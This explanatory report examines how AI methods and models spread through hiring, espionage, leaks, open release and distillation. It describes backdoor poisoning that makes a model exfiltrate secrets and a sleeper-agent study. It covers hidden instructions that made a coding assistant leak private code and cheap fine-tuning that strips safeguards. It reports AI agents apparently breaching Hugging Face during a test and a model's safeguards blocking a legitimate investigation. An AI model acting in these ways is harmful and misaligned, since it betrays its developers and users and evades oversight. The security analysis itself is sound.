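Knowing that GPT-3 worked apparently helped well-resourced developers more than any single detail of how OpenAI had built it would have. The missing code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as it delayed Meta, presumably because Meta had more engineers who could write their own. So a leaked codebase might help a small group more than a large company, as long as the group can get the compute to use it.

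These numbers are one researcher's guesses, and the first is especially shaky. A DeepMind researcher told Cottier that the company had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier could not tell whether inside information, the paper or the later excitement had made the difference. In every case he studied, the developers had published their model's architecture and training details, so the delays are weak evidence of how long replication takes when developers withhold them. He also had no way to count secret projects, and he left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered up to then. Hiring is not among his four mechanisms either, although it is an obvious way to get expertise, the second-largest obstacle.

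### Skill that papers leave out

Some of that expertise was tacit knowledge. Cottier thought that the core team for a GPT-3-like model needed at least two years of combined experience working on language models with billions of parameters, including practice in finding faults and using the chips efficiently. It is much harder to explain in a paper how to diagnose a failing training run than to report the settings of a successful one.

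He also estimated how far money could replace this experience. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could have afforded more mistakes. Part of the $8 million difference comes from the laboratories' cheaper access to chips rather than their skill. Tacit knowledge seems to make replication cheaper, but a group that lacks it can still learn by trial and error if it has enough compute.

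The classic study of tacit knowledge in a dangerous technology is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), which draws on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on the recollections of people who had designed them. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if all the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would to some extent be "uninvented". A later generation could still make them, but would have to reinvent part of the work, even with the old documents.

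A summary in *The Independent* describes how badly the Manhattan Project's physicists misjudged the task of designing the first atomic bombs. They expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

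Detailed documents did not remove the need for this kind of work. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) recounts how the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the Soviet Union a description and diagram of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The first Soviet test followed in August 1949. Missing know-how cannot explain the whole four years, because the Soviet Union also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. As with GPT-3, getting the physical input may have delayed the follower more than missing knowledge did.

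An American experiment in the 1960s is evidence to the contrary. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, in Nautilus, describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about how nuclear weapons work and asked them to produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified information. They succeeded, but they never had to build the bomb. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Dennis, lists requirements for a weapon that don't apply to a design on paper, including specialists in materials and electronics and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

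AI development probably depends less on tacit knowledge than bomb-making does. Code can capture much of the practical skill, and others can run it without its author's help. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 said that a high school student could do the same with Nvidia's published code and enough money. AI researchers can also test an idea many times on small models, whereas bomb designers get few full tests or none. But the code helps less with the largest training runs, which are too expensive to repeat and may fail in ways that small ones don't. Tacit knowledge therefore protects a leading developer's newest methods better than its older ones, which tend to end up in public software. That protection is much weaker when employees who have the knowledge leave.

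### Hiring and non-compete clauses

A researcher who changes employers may lawfully take their general skill and experience, along with knowledge that is already common in the field. They may not take trade secrets, which are valuable information that the employer has taken reasonable steps to keep confidential. Copying code or documents is clearly forbidden, and trade secrets are generally protected even if the researcher has only memorised them.

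The boundary is hard to enforce. In American law, the knowledge that an expensive line of research failed can be a trade secret. A researcher who changes companies can hardly forget that knowledge and might use it simply by not suggesting the idea, and nobody would notice. Brundage observes that people move between AI companies "all the time, bringing secrets with them". He expects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much.

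A non-compete clause forbids employees to work for a competitor for a set period after they leave, so their old employer does not have to police what they remember. California, where several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such clauses for employees since the nineteenth century. Its courts also refuse to block someone from taking a job on the grounds that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets in it. An engineer can therefore leave one laboratory on Friday and start at its rival on Monday. The first company can sue over the misuse of a particular secret, but it has to show that the misuse has happened or is about to happen.

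English law allows non-competes that go no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them for some of its staff in Britain, typically for six months and for up to a year for some senior researchers. The company kept paying them during the non-compete period.

Companies will pay large sums for people who know how to build leading models. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple for a new laboratory, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Some researchers also return to companies they left. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that former OpenAI staff had launched the year before. All eight inventors of the transformer eventually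 left Google, and one returned in 2024.

Such offers suggest that the published literature leaves out something valuable. It is hard to tell from them how much is secret, since a company also pays for a researcher's future ideas and perhaps to harm a competitor. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival in the main kind of language model. Researchers' frequent moves between companies could help explain such small gaps, as could independent discovery and learning from each other's products.

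Tacit knowledge makes a hire more useful than a leaked document, because the new employee can adapt a method to different chips and notice when it is not working. Colleagues who move together can bring even more, as each may know a different part of the method. If Cottier was right that four experienced people and $10 million could have replicated GPT-3, a wealthy company needed to recruit only a few people to do it. The largest models now cost far more and take bigger teams, so four people would be a smaller part of what a company new to the field needs.

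A non-compete clause is better at slowing the spread of particular methods than the spread of skill. By the formula for the time a method saves, a method that triples efficiency is worth a year's lead if the field's efficiency triples annually, so a one-year clause would cover the whole lead. A six-month clause would do so only if the field's efficiency grew at least ninefold a year. But a researcher won't forget how to run a large training job in a year. They will start the new job with outdated methods and most of their skill, and will soon learn the new employer's methods.

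## How methods are taken by insiders, spies and intruders

A researcher who moves to a rival may lawfully use their skills there, but may not take copies of their old employer's files. Some people take copies anyway. Others obtain methods by recording meetings, befriending engineers or breaking into networks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 such attack routes. They count an insider who passes on a secret as an attacker, even if the employer gave that person full access to it.

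### How RAND rated the attack routes

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended and another ten contributed to remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts at more length. The participants judged whether each route was feasible for each of five grades of attacker, and the researchers converted the yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5. They then compared these scores with similar ratings of the defences to see where their proposed protection was too weak or too strong.

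The grades, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC), come from its earlier framework for model weights.

| Grade | Typical attackers | People and time for one operation | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with some expertise, for several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, for several months | $1 million |
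| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, for a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, for their highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, for several years | $1 billion |

An insider has far less money than a criminal syndicate but already has access. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending robustly against either takes about the same investment.

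The 44 routes fall into nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Breaking the encryption that protects a login system |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy of a document |
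| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Corrupting a model's training data |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing an employee |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Planting a microphone |
| Physical access | 9 | Taking a laptop from a hotel room |
| Supply chain | 4 | Tampering with a software package that the developer uses |

Real attacks usually combine several routes. For example, a spy might bribe a cleaner to photograph a password, then use it to copy a repository.

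The workshop participants consistently gave human intelligence the highest priority. This category includes bribery, extortion and seduction, and an intelligence service can also train an agent for years before getting them hired. The mix of experts may have influenced this result, since three of them specialised in human-intelligence attacks and only one in supply chains. It is also hard to tell how close the ratings were, because the appendix that RAND cites for the full scores is about compartmentalisation.

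### Six routes that RAND added for methods

RAND took 38 of the routes from its framework for weights and added six for methods, mainly because people can pass on a method by communicating it. Five of the six involve watching, listening or talking:

- External surveillance is watching or listening from outside the building. One directional microphone on sale has an effective range of 150 metres.
- Internal surveillance uses a device hidden inside. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device in it, which the Americans did not find until 1952.
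- Shoulder surfing is reading someone's screen in person. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers captured sensitive information in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.
- Elicitation is steering a friendly conversation towards a secret. According to Mint, OpenAI warns its staff about a spy who brings a child to a playground and chats to an employee there about work.
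- Former employees carry methods in their heads, and may not realise that a particular piece of knowledge is proprietary.
- In staged data poisoning, an attacker corrupts training data so that the finished model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a date or phrase, and then copies secrets to a less secure place.

A glimpse of a whiteboard may be enough to steal a training method. Watching and listening can also help someone steal weights, but only as a step in a larger operation, for example by revealing a password.

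Data poisoning is the least proven of the six. Researchers at Anthropic have shown that a model can hide such a trigger. They trained one to insert security flaws into its code when the year in the prompt changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But they planted the trigger in a model they controlled, and RAND gives no example of a theft by this route.

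### Amateurs and coding assistants

The experts judged several routes feasible even for an OC1 attacker, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former staff, compromised software packages and tricks played on employees. These routes take little skill because they rely on the defender's mistakes. For example, RAND's earlier framework reports that 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions to the website GitHub contain unprotected secrets, such as access keys. In December 2022 hackers replaced a package used by a test version of PyTorch, a common tool for building AI models, and their version extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

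A feasible route will not necessarily yield a valuable method. An amateur who finds an exposed password may reach only part of a company's systems and might not recognise an important training technique there. The ratings are more useful as a warning that expensive defences against spies will achieve little if a developer neglects basic security.

A company's own AI tools can also leak its methods. For example, its coding assistant may be able to search all its code, including a repository with a training recipe that an engineer has no permission to open. When the engineer asks for help with a similar program, the assistant may suggest lines from the recipe. An intruder who has taken over the engineer's account could ask for those lines deliberately. RAND cites a flaw that researchers demonstrated in GitHub's assistant in 2025, where hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal source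 code from a victim's private repositories.

A developer can reduce this risk by giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it. But this does not help if the developer has trained the assistant on the restricted code, because the assistant may then reproduce parts of that code for any user.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre technology

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer and gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains AI models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. According to the 2024 indictment, he avoided detection by pasting text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading the PDFs.

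Meanwhile Ding was discussing a senior job with Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used Ding's Google identity card to make it look as if he was at the office.

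The files described Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of chips for a training run, and a custom networking card. They would help someone build and operate a large computing cluster. The coordinating software fits RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight, but the chip designs probably do not. None of the files was a trained model. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files at one stage and more than 1,000 at another. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets.

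In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, intended or knew that this would benefit the Chinese government. The remaining convictions do not establish that Ding gave the material to China, although some later news reports still say he did.

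On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The sentencing guidelines recommended no more than six months, which Chhabria thought too little for a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding's lawyers had argued at the trial that many Google employees and contractors could open the documents, and that nobody had shown they were used commercially. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. The American government has also sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

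### The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. In April 2023, executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the person had no ties to a foreign government.

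The newspaper did not identify the hacker or report which methods the employees had discussed, so the value of the stolen details is unknown. Even without access to a model, the intruder could have learned how OpenAI was improving its models or which ideas had failed.

### What xAI alleges against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its Grok models. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files to his own storage, sold about $7 million of company shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI. Such an order keeps things as they are until the court can examine the evidence, and is not a finding that he stole anything.

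The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had recruited Li and others to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged the recruits to steal, or that they had used any stolen secrets in their new jobs. Even if employees did copy xAI's files, xAI might have no claim against the company that hired them.

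Such disputes are becoming familiar. Mint reports that OpenAI and Apple have also been in court over claims that recruits took confidential files to their new employer.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

In September 2026, a routine check at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind a conference-room television. Executives often used the room for internal meetings and briefings with government officials. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) shows hidden-camera footage in which, prosecutors say, Abdulrahman Alfozan checks the device. Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, had joined the company in July 2025. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

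The US Department of Justice announced in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that a Saudi national had been charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. A grand jury indicted him on 27 October. According to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*, the indictment covers only about 28 September to 5 October, and the maximum sentence is five years. His lawyer has called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

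Prosecutors arguing against bail have suggested a wider scheme. They say that Alfozan exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes a filing in which they say he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

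They gave more detail on 23 November. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings from OpenAI in September. Many contained discussions of "what may be trade secrets". He had apparently labelled the recordings by date and subject, used AI to transcribe some, and uploaded at least some to Dropbox.

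Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours. It also reports that, according to prosecutors, the engineer repeatedly asked OpenAI's Codex tool about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state. This resembles the problem with internal assistants, but it is unclear whether he learned anything from Codex that he had no right to know.

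Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no covert ties to the Saudi government, and say he gave investigators access to his phone. Chhabria, who also handled Ding's case, had questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence of a more serious crime. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported his release in late November, and *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January.

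OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The recordings might still include training methods, since staff discussed confidential research in the room. But the subjects prosecutors have named are mostly commercial, such as partnerships, and no court has yet decided whether any recording contains a trade secret.

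### Why it is hard to prove that a developer used a stolen method

American criminal law forbids copying a trade secret with intent to benefit someone other than its owner, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had trained a model with Google's files. A record of the uploads is good evidence of copying. A company that sues a rival has a harder task, because it generally has to show that the rival disclosed or used the secret, or acquired it knowing or having reason to know that it was stolen.

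A rival's model is poor evidence that the rival used stolen methods, because its weights reveal little about how it was trained. Different training recipes can produce models with similar abilities, and the same recipe produces different weights when the data change. Stolen weights are easier to recognise, because a copy behaves like the original and may respond to a secret passphrase that the original developer built in.

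A sudden improvement in the rival's models would not prove theft either, since a threefold gain from a stolen method might look like a year of ordinary progress. Outsiders see only the models the rival releases and usually have to guess how much compute went into them, so they could easily miss a gain of that size.

The rival may also have obtained the method lawfully. Trade-secret law allows people to discover a secret independently or work it out from a product they bought, and AI developers often do both.

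Better evidence would come from inside the rival company. Its code might repeat the original's odd variable names or mistakes. Its experiment logs might show the team choosing unusual settings on the first attempt, and a new employee might have described a former employer's method in a message to colleagues. The accuser needs some of this evidence to make a convincing complaint, but most of it is in files the accuser cannot see. A foreign company may refuse to hand them over even if an American court orders it to. A developer can put a different hidden mark in each copy of a document to trace a leak, but the mark disappears when someone rewrites the method in their own code.

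Theft of a hardware design can be easier to prove than theft of a training method, because a finished language model cannot be compared side by side with a rival's training recipe. The self-driving car company Waymo became suspicious of Uber when a supplier accidentally sent Waymo an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's own. Uber settled the resulting lawsuit in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

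### How well trade-secret law deters theft

The law deters people from copying files better than it deters companies from using what they have learned. An employee who downloads hundreds of documents risks leaving evidence for prosecutors. Someone who memorises a technique that takes two sentences to explain leaves no such evidence, and a new employer can adopt the technique with little risk of losing a lawsuit. The law therefore gives the least practical protection to short, simple methods, which can be among the most valuable.

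Even for copying, the punishment may be modest. American sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, which is hard to establish if nobody can show what the thief did with the material. This may be why the recommended sentence for Ding was so short. A year in prison is still a serious deterrent to an engineer with a well-paid career in California, but less so to one who plans to leave the country. Ali Alzabarah, a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. A foreign government risks even less, because its agent is the one who may go to prison.

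Civil courts can act faster. If a method is valuable for only a year, an order that keeps a recruit away from related work for six months may protect the method's owner better than damages awarded several years later. But the owner has to discover the theft quickly to benefit.

### Thefts that nobody has reported

Detection often comes late or by luck. Ding started uploading files in May 2022. According to the indictment, Google did not discover the full extent of the uploads until late December 2023, after it learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at a conference in Beijing. OpenAI's staff happened to check the right room, apparently after weeks of recordings. The public heard about the forum intrusion only because someone told a newspaper.

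Known cases must therefore undercount thefts, but nobody can say by how much. Randy Watt, a security consultant quoted by Mint, thinks that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he gives no data, and his company sells security assessments. Known cases also over-represent people who left files, devices or messages that investigators could find, compared with those who relied on memory. They cannot show whether spies or ordinary job changes move more methods between companies.

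No one has shown that a recipient in any of these cases used the material to train a better model, let alone one with a dangerous capability. Google's designs would help someone build a cluster that could train either harmless or dangerous models, and the public evidence suggests that the disputes at OpenAI and xAI are mainly about commercial advantage. But use is very hard to prove, so the lack of a confirmed example is only weak evidence that stolen methods have not contributed to a dangerous model.

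## How finished models spread through release, theft and copying of outputs

Most people who get finished models do so lawfully, because the developer has published the weights. A few models have leaked. A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs, without having the original's weights or knowing its training method.

### Deliberate release

Bengio and colleagues arrange the degrees to which developers can share a model on a scale, shortened here. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples.

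| Access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Use the model through an app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Order a customised version, which stays on the developer's servers | GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
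| Weights, data and code | Study and repeat the training as well | BLOOM |

Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, meaning the developer releases the weights but withholds the training code and data. Meta's Llama releases, for example, include code for running the models but not for training them. A developer can therefore give away a capability while keeping much of the method secret.

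Open weights let people who cannot afford to train a leading model adapt one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it without sending sensitive data to another company. They can also help defenders. After intruders broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to use a commercial model to help analyse the attack. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, the model's safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead did the analysis on its own servers with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

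Nobody can undo an open release. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can post it elsewhere. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix the model for every customer at once, but if the model is open-weight, the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer also can no longer watch for patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Other people may modify the model several times and pass it between countries, after which its spread and effects are hard to follow, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

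The developer must therefore find any dangerous capability before release. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for such capabilities before publishing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI also trained versions of gpt-oss to behave as a malicious user might want, and reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

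Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, did about as well on the biology test. This supports the argument that releasing a new model adds little "marginal risk" if similar models are already public. But the next developer can make the same argument for a slightly better model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

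### Why safeguards do not survive release

A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and the refusals depend on the same weights as everything else it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model further and change how it responds to those requests. The model usually keeps the ability to fulfill them, because safety training mostly affects when a model uses its knowledge and erases little of it.

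This retraining is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. In another, even harmless training data weakened the safeguards, so a business that adapts a model for customer service could damage them by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

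Most people who want an unrestricted model don't need to know how to make one, because they can download someone else's. A model's size is more of an obstacle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of hardware and some expertise.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of closed models too. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own API. On this view, restricting open release would address one way of exploiting the weakness without fixing it. That is true, but a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the customer's data, close the account and delete the altered model. It can do none of these things once the customer has the weights.

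Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also damage useful abilities.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Copies spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the model. That July, it published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

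In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it closely resembled a model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 and marked so that it could recognise copies.

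In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND cites these two incidents as permanent leaks of leading models, though it considers only one a clear case. The developers had given the files to outsiders, and someone passed them on. As far as anyone knows, neither incident involved a break-in. The same arithmetic applies as with the 50 employees, except that the people with access worked for other organisations, where the developer had even less control over them.

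### The record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. The two leaks do not contradict this if "theft" means that an outsider broke in or an employee of the developer took the file without permission. The distinction makes little difference to the spread of dangerous capabilities, because a leaked file works as well as a stolen one.

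The best-known breaches at AI companies in 2026 do not seem to have changed the record on stolen weights. In March, a badly configured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes draft announcements of an unreleased model among them but mentions no weights. In a separate attack on Hugging Face, intruders reached internal datasets and stole credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models, but when it disclosed the attack it was still checking whether they had taken customer or partner data. OpenAI reported in August that its AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test.

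As with stolen methods, the lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model could run it on its own servers for years without anyone outside noticing. Alternatively, thieves may have made little effort to steal models because open-weight models have been less than a year behind the best closed ones.

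### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 analysis, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They listed 38 ways an attacker might get closer to a model's weights. They included a route only if there was evidence that someone had used it against a real computer system, several experts testified that it had been used secretly, or most experts thought it was new but likely.

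The routes fall into the same nine categories that the later framework uses for methods. The physical routes go as far as an armed break-in or a military takeover, but many of the tools on the list are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each of the five grades of attacker, OC1 to OC5. The score is a rough likelihood that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. A leading AI developer should be better protected, but the scores understate the danger from repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65%.

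Eight of the routes were probably feasible for states but out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders. The experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do, so the ratings for states, where the stakes are highest, are the least certain. They agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, which fits the history of the two leaks.

A thief might want the weights because running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cites a reported $78 million as the cost of training GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent for producing 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) with it. For the price of the training, someone with the weights could have generated nearly 12 trillion words. The main physical obstacle to theft is the size of the file, which for a leading model runs to terabytes. At 100 megabits a second, an intruder would need about 22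 hours to copy each terabyte, during which the defender might notice.

### How distillation works

Distillation avoids the file altogether. The developer of a "student" model typically goes through these steps:

1. It chooses a student, often an open-weight model that already has broad knowledge.
2. It writes or collects a large number of prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming.
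3. It sends the prompts to a stronger "teacher" model and saves the answers, including the reasoning if the teacher shows any.
4. It throws away bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the mathematics.
5. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts.

In the last step, the training algorithm reads each saved answer one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time) and compares it with the student's prediction. If the student gave the teacher's actual next word a probability of q, the penalty is

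−ln(q)

so a student that gave the word a 50% chance receives a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 90% receives only 0.11. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over all the answers.

A company that distils its own model can do better, because it can see the probability p that the teacher gave to every possible next word. The penalty is then the sum of −p × ln(q) over all those words, where q is the student's probability for the same word, so the student also learns which other words were nearly as likely. A customer usually sees only the word that the teacher chose, and needs more examples to learn the same thing.

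Some developers go beyond imitating another model's outputs. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter to a congressional committee, dated 12 February 2026, in which OpenAI claims that Chinese companies now combine artificial training data, large-scale data cleaning and preference-based reinforcement learning. With this approach, the teacher model can also compare the student model's answers so that the developer can reward the better ones.

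### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation easily transfers a model's style of response. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to fine-tune the smallest version of LLaMA, for less than $600 in total. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions in much the same way as the OpenAI model.

A model trained on another model's answers can seem more capable than it is. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a range of small models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in tests of factual knowledge, programming and similar skills, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that were well represented in their training data. They had learned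 the confident, well-organised style of ChatGPT's answers without the knowledge behind them.

Later results with stronger student models were better. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published smaller models it had trained on R1's worked solutions. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from an American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher. Distillation probably worked well because the base model already had most of the mathematical knowledge it needed, and the worked solutions taught it how to use that knowledge. If so, distillation should work best for a developer that already has a good model.

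The student model does not learn facts that never appear in the teacher's answers, and a small student may lack the capacity to learn everything that does appear. The student's developer also learns little about how the teacher was made. When a better teacher appears, the developer must copy its outputs in turn, just as a thief would have to steal the new weights.

A teacher model's safeguards can limit distillation but not the use of stolen weights, because a distiller has to get answers from the teacher. A model that refuses to discuss biological weapons supplies few examples on the subject. The safeguards do much less to stop the transfer of general skills, and someone could use ordinary requests to distil the coding and reasoning skills behind Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that the resulting models are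 unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek might have distilled its models improperly. In the letter of February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. It also described how Chinese companies reached its models through intermediaries and unauthorised resellers, which hid where the requests came from.

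On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on use from China. In a June letter to two American senators, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), the company accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

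If those figures are right, the average account in the Alibaba case made about 26 requests a day. A busy programmer might easily make that many. This suggests why a company would spread the work over thousands of accounts and why Anthropic might struggle to spot any one of them.

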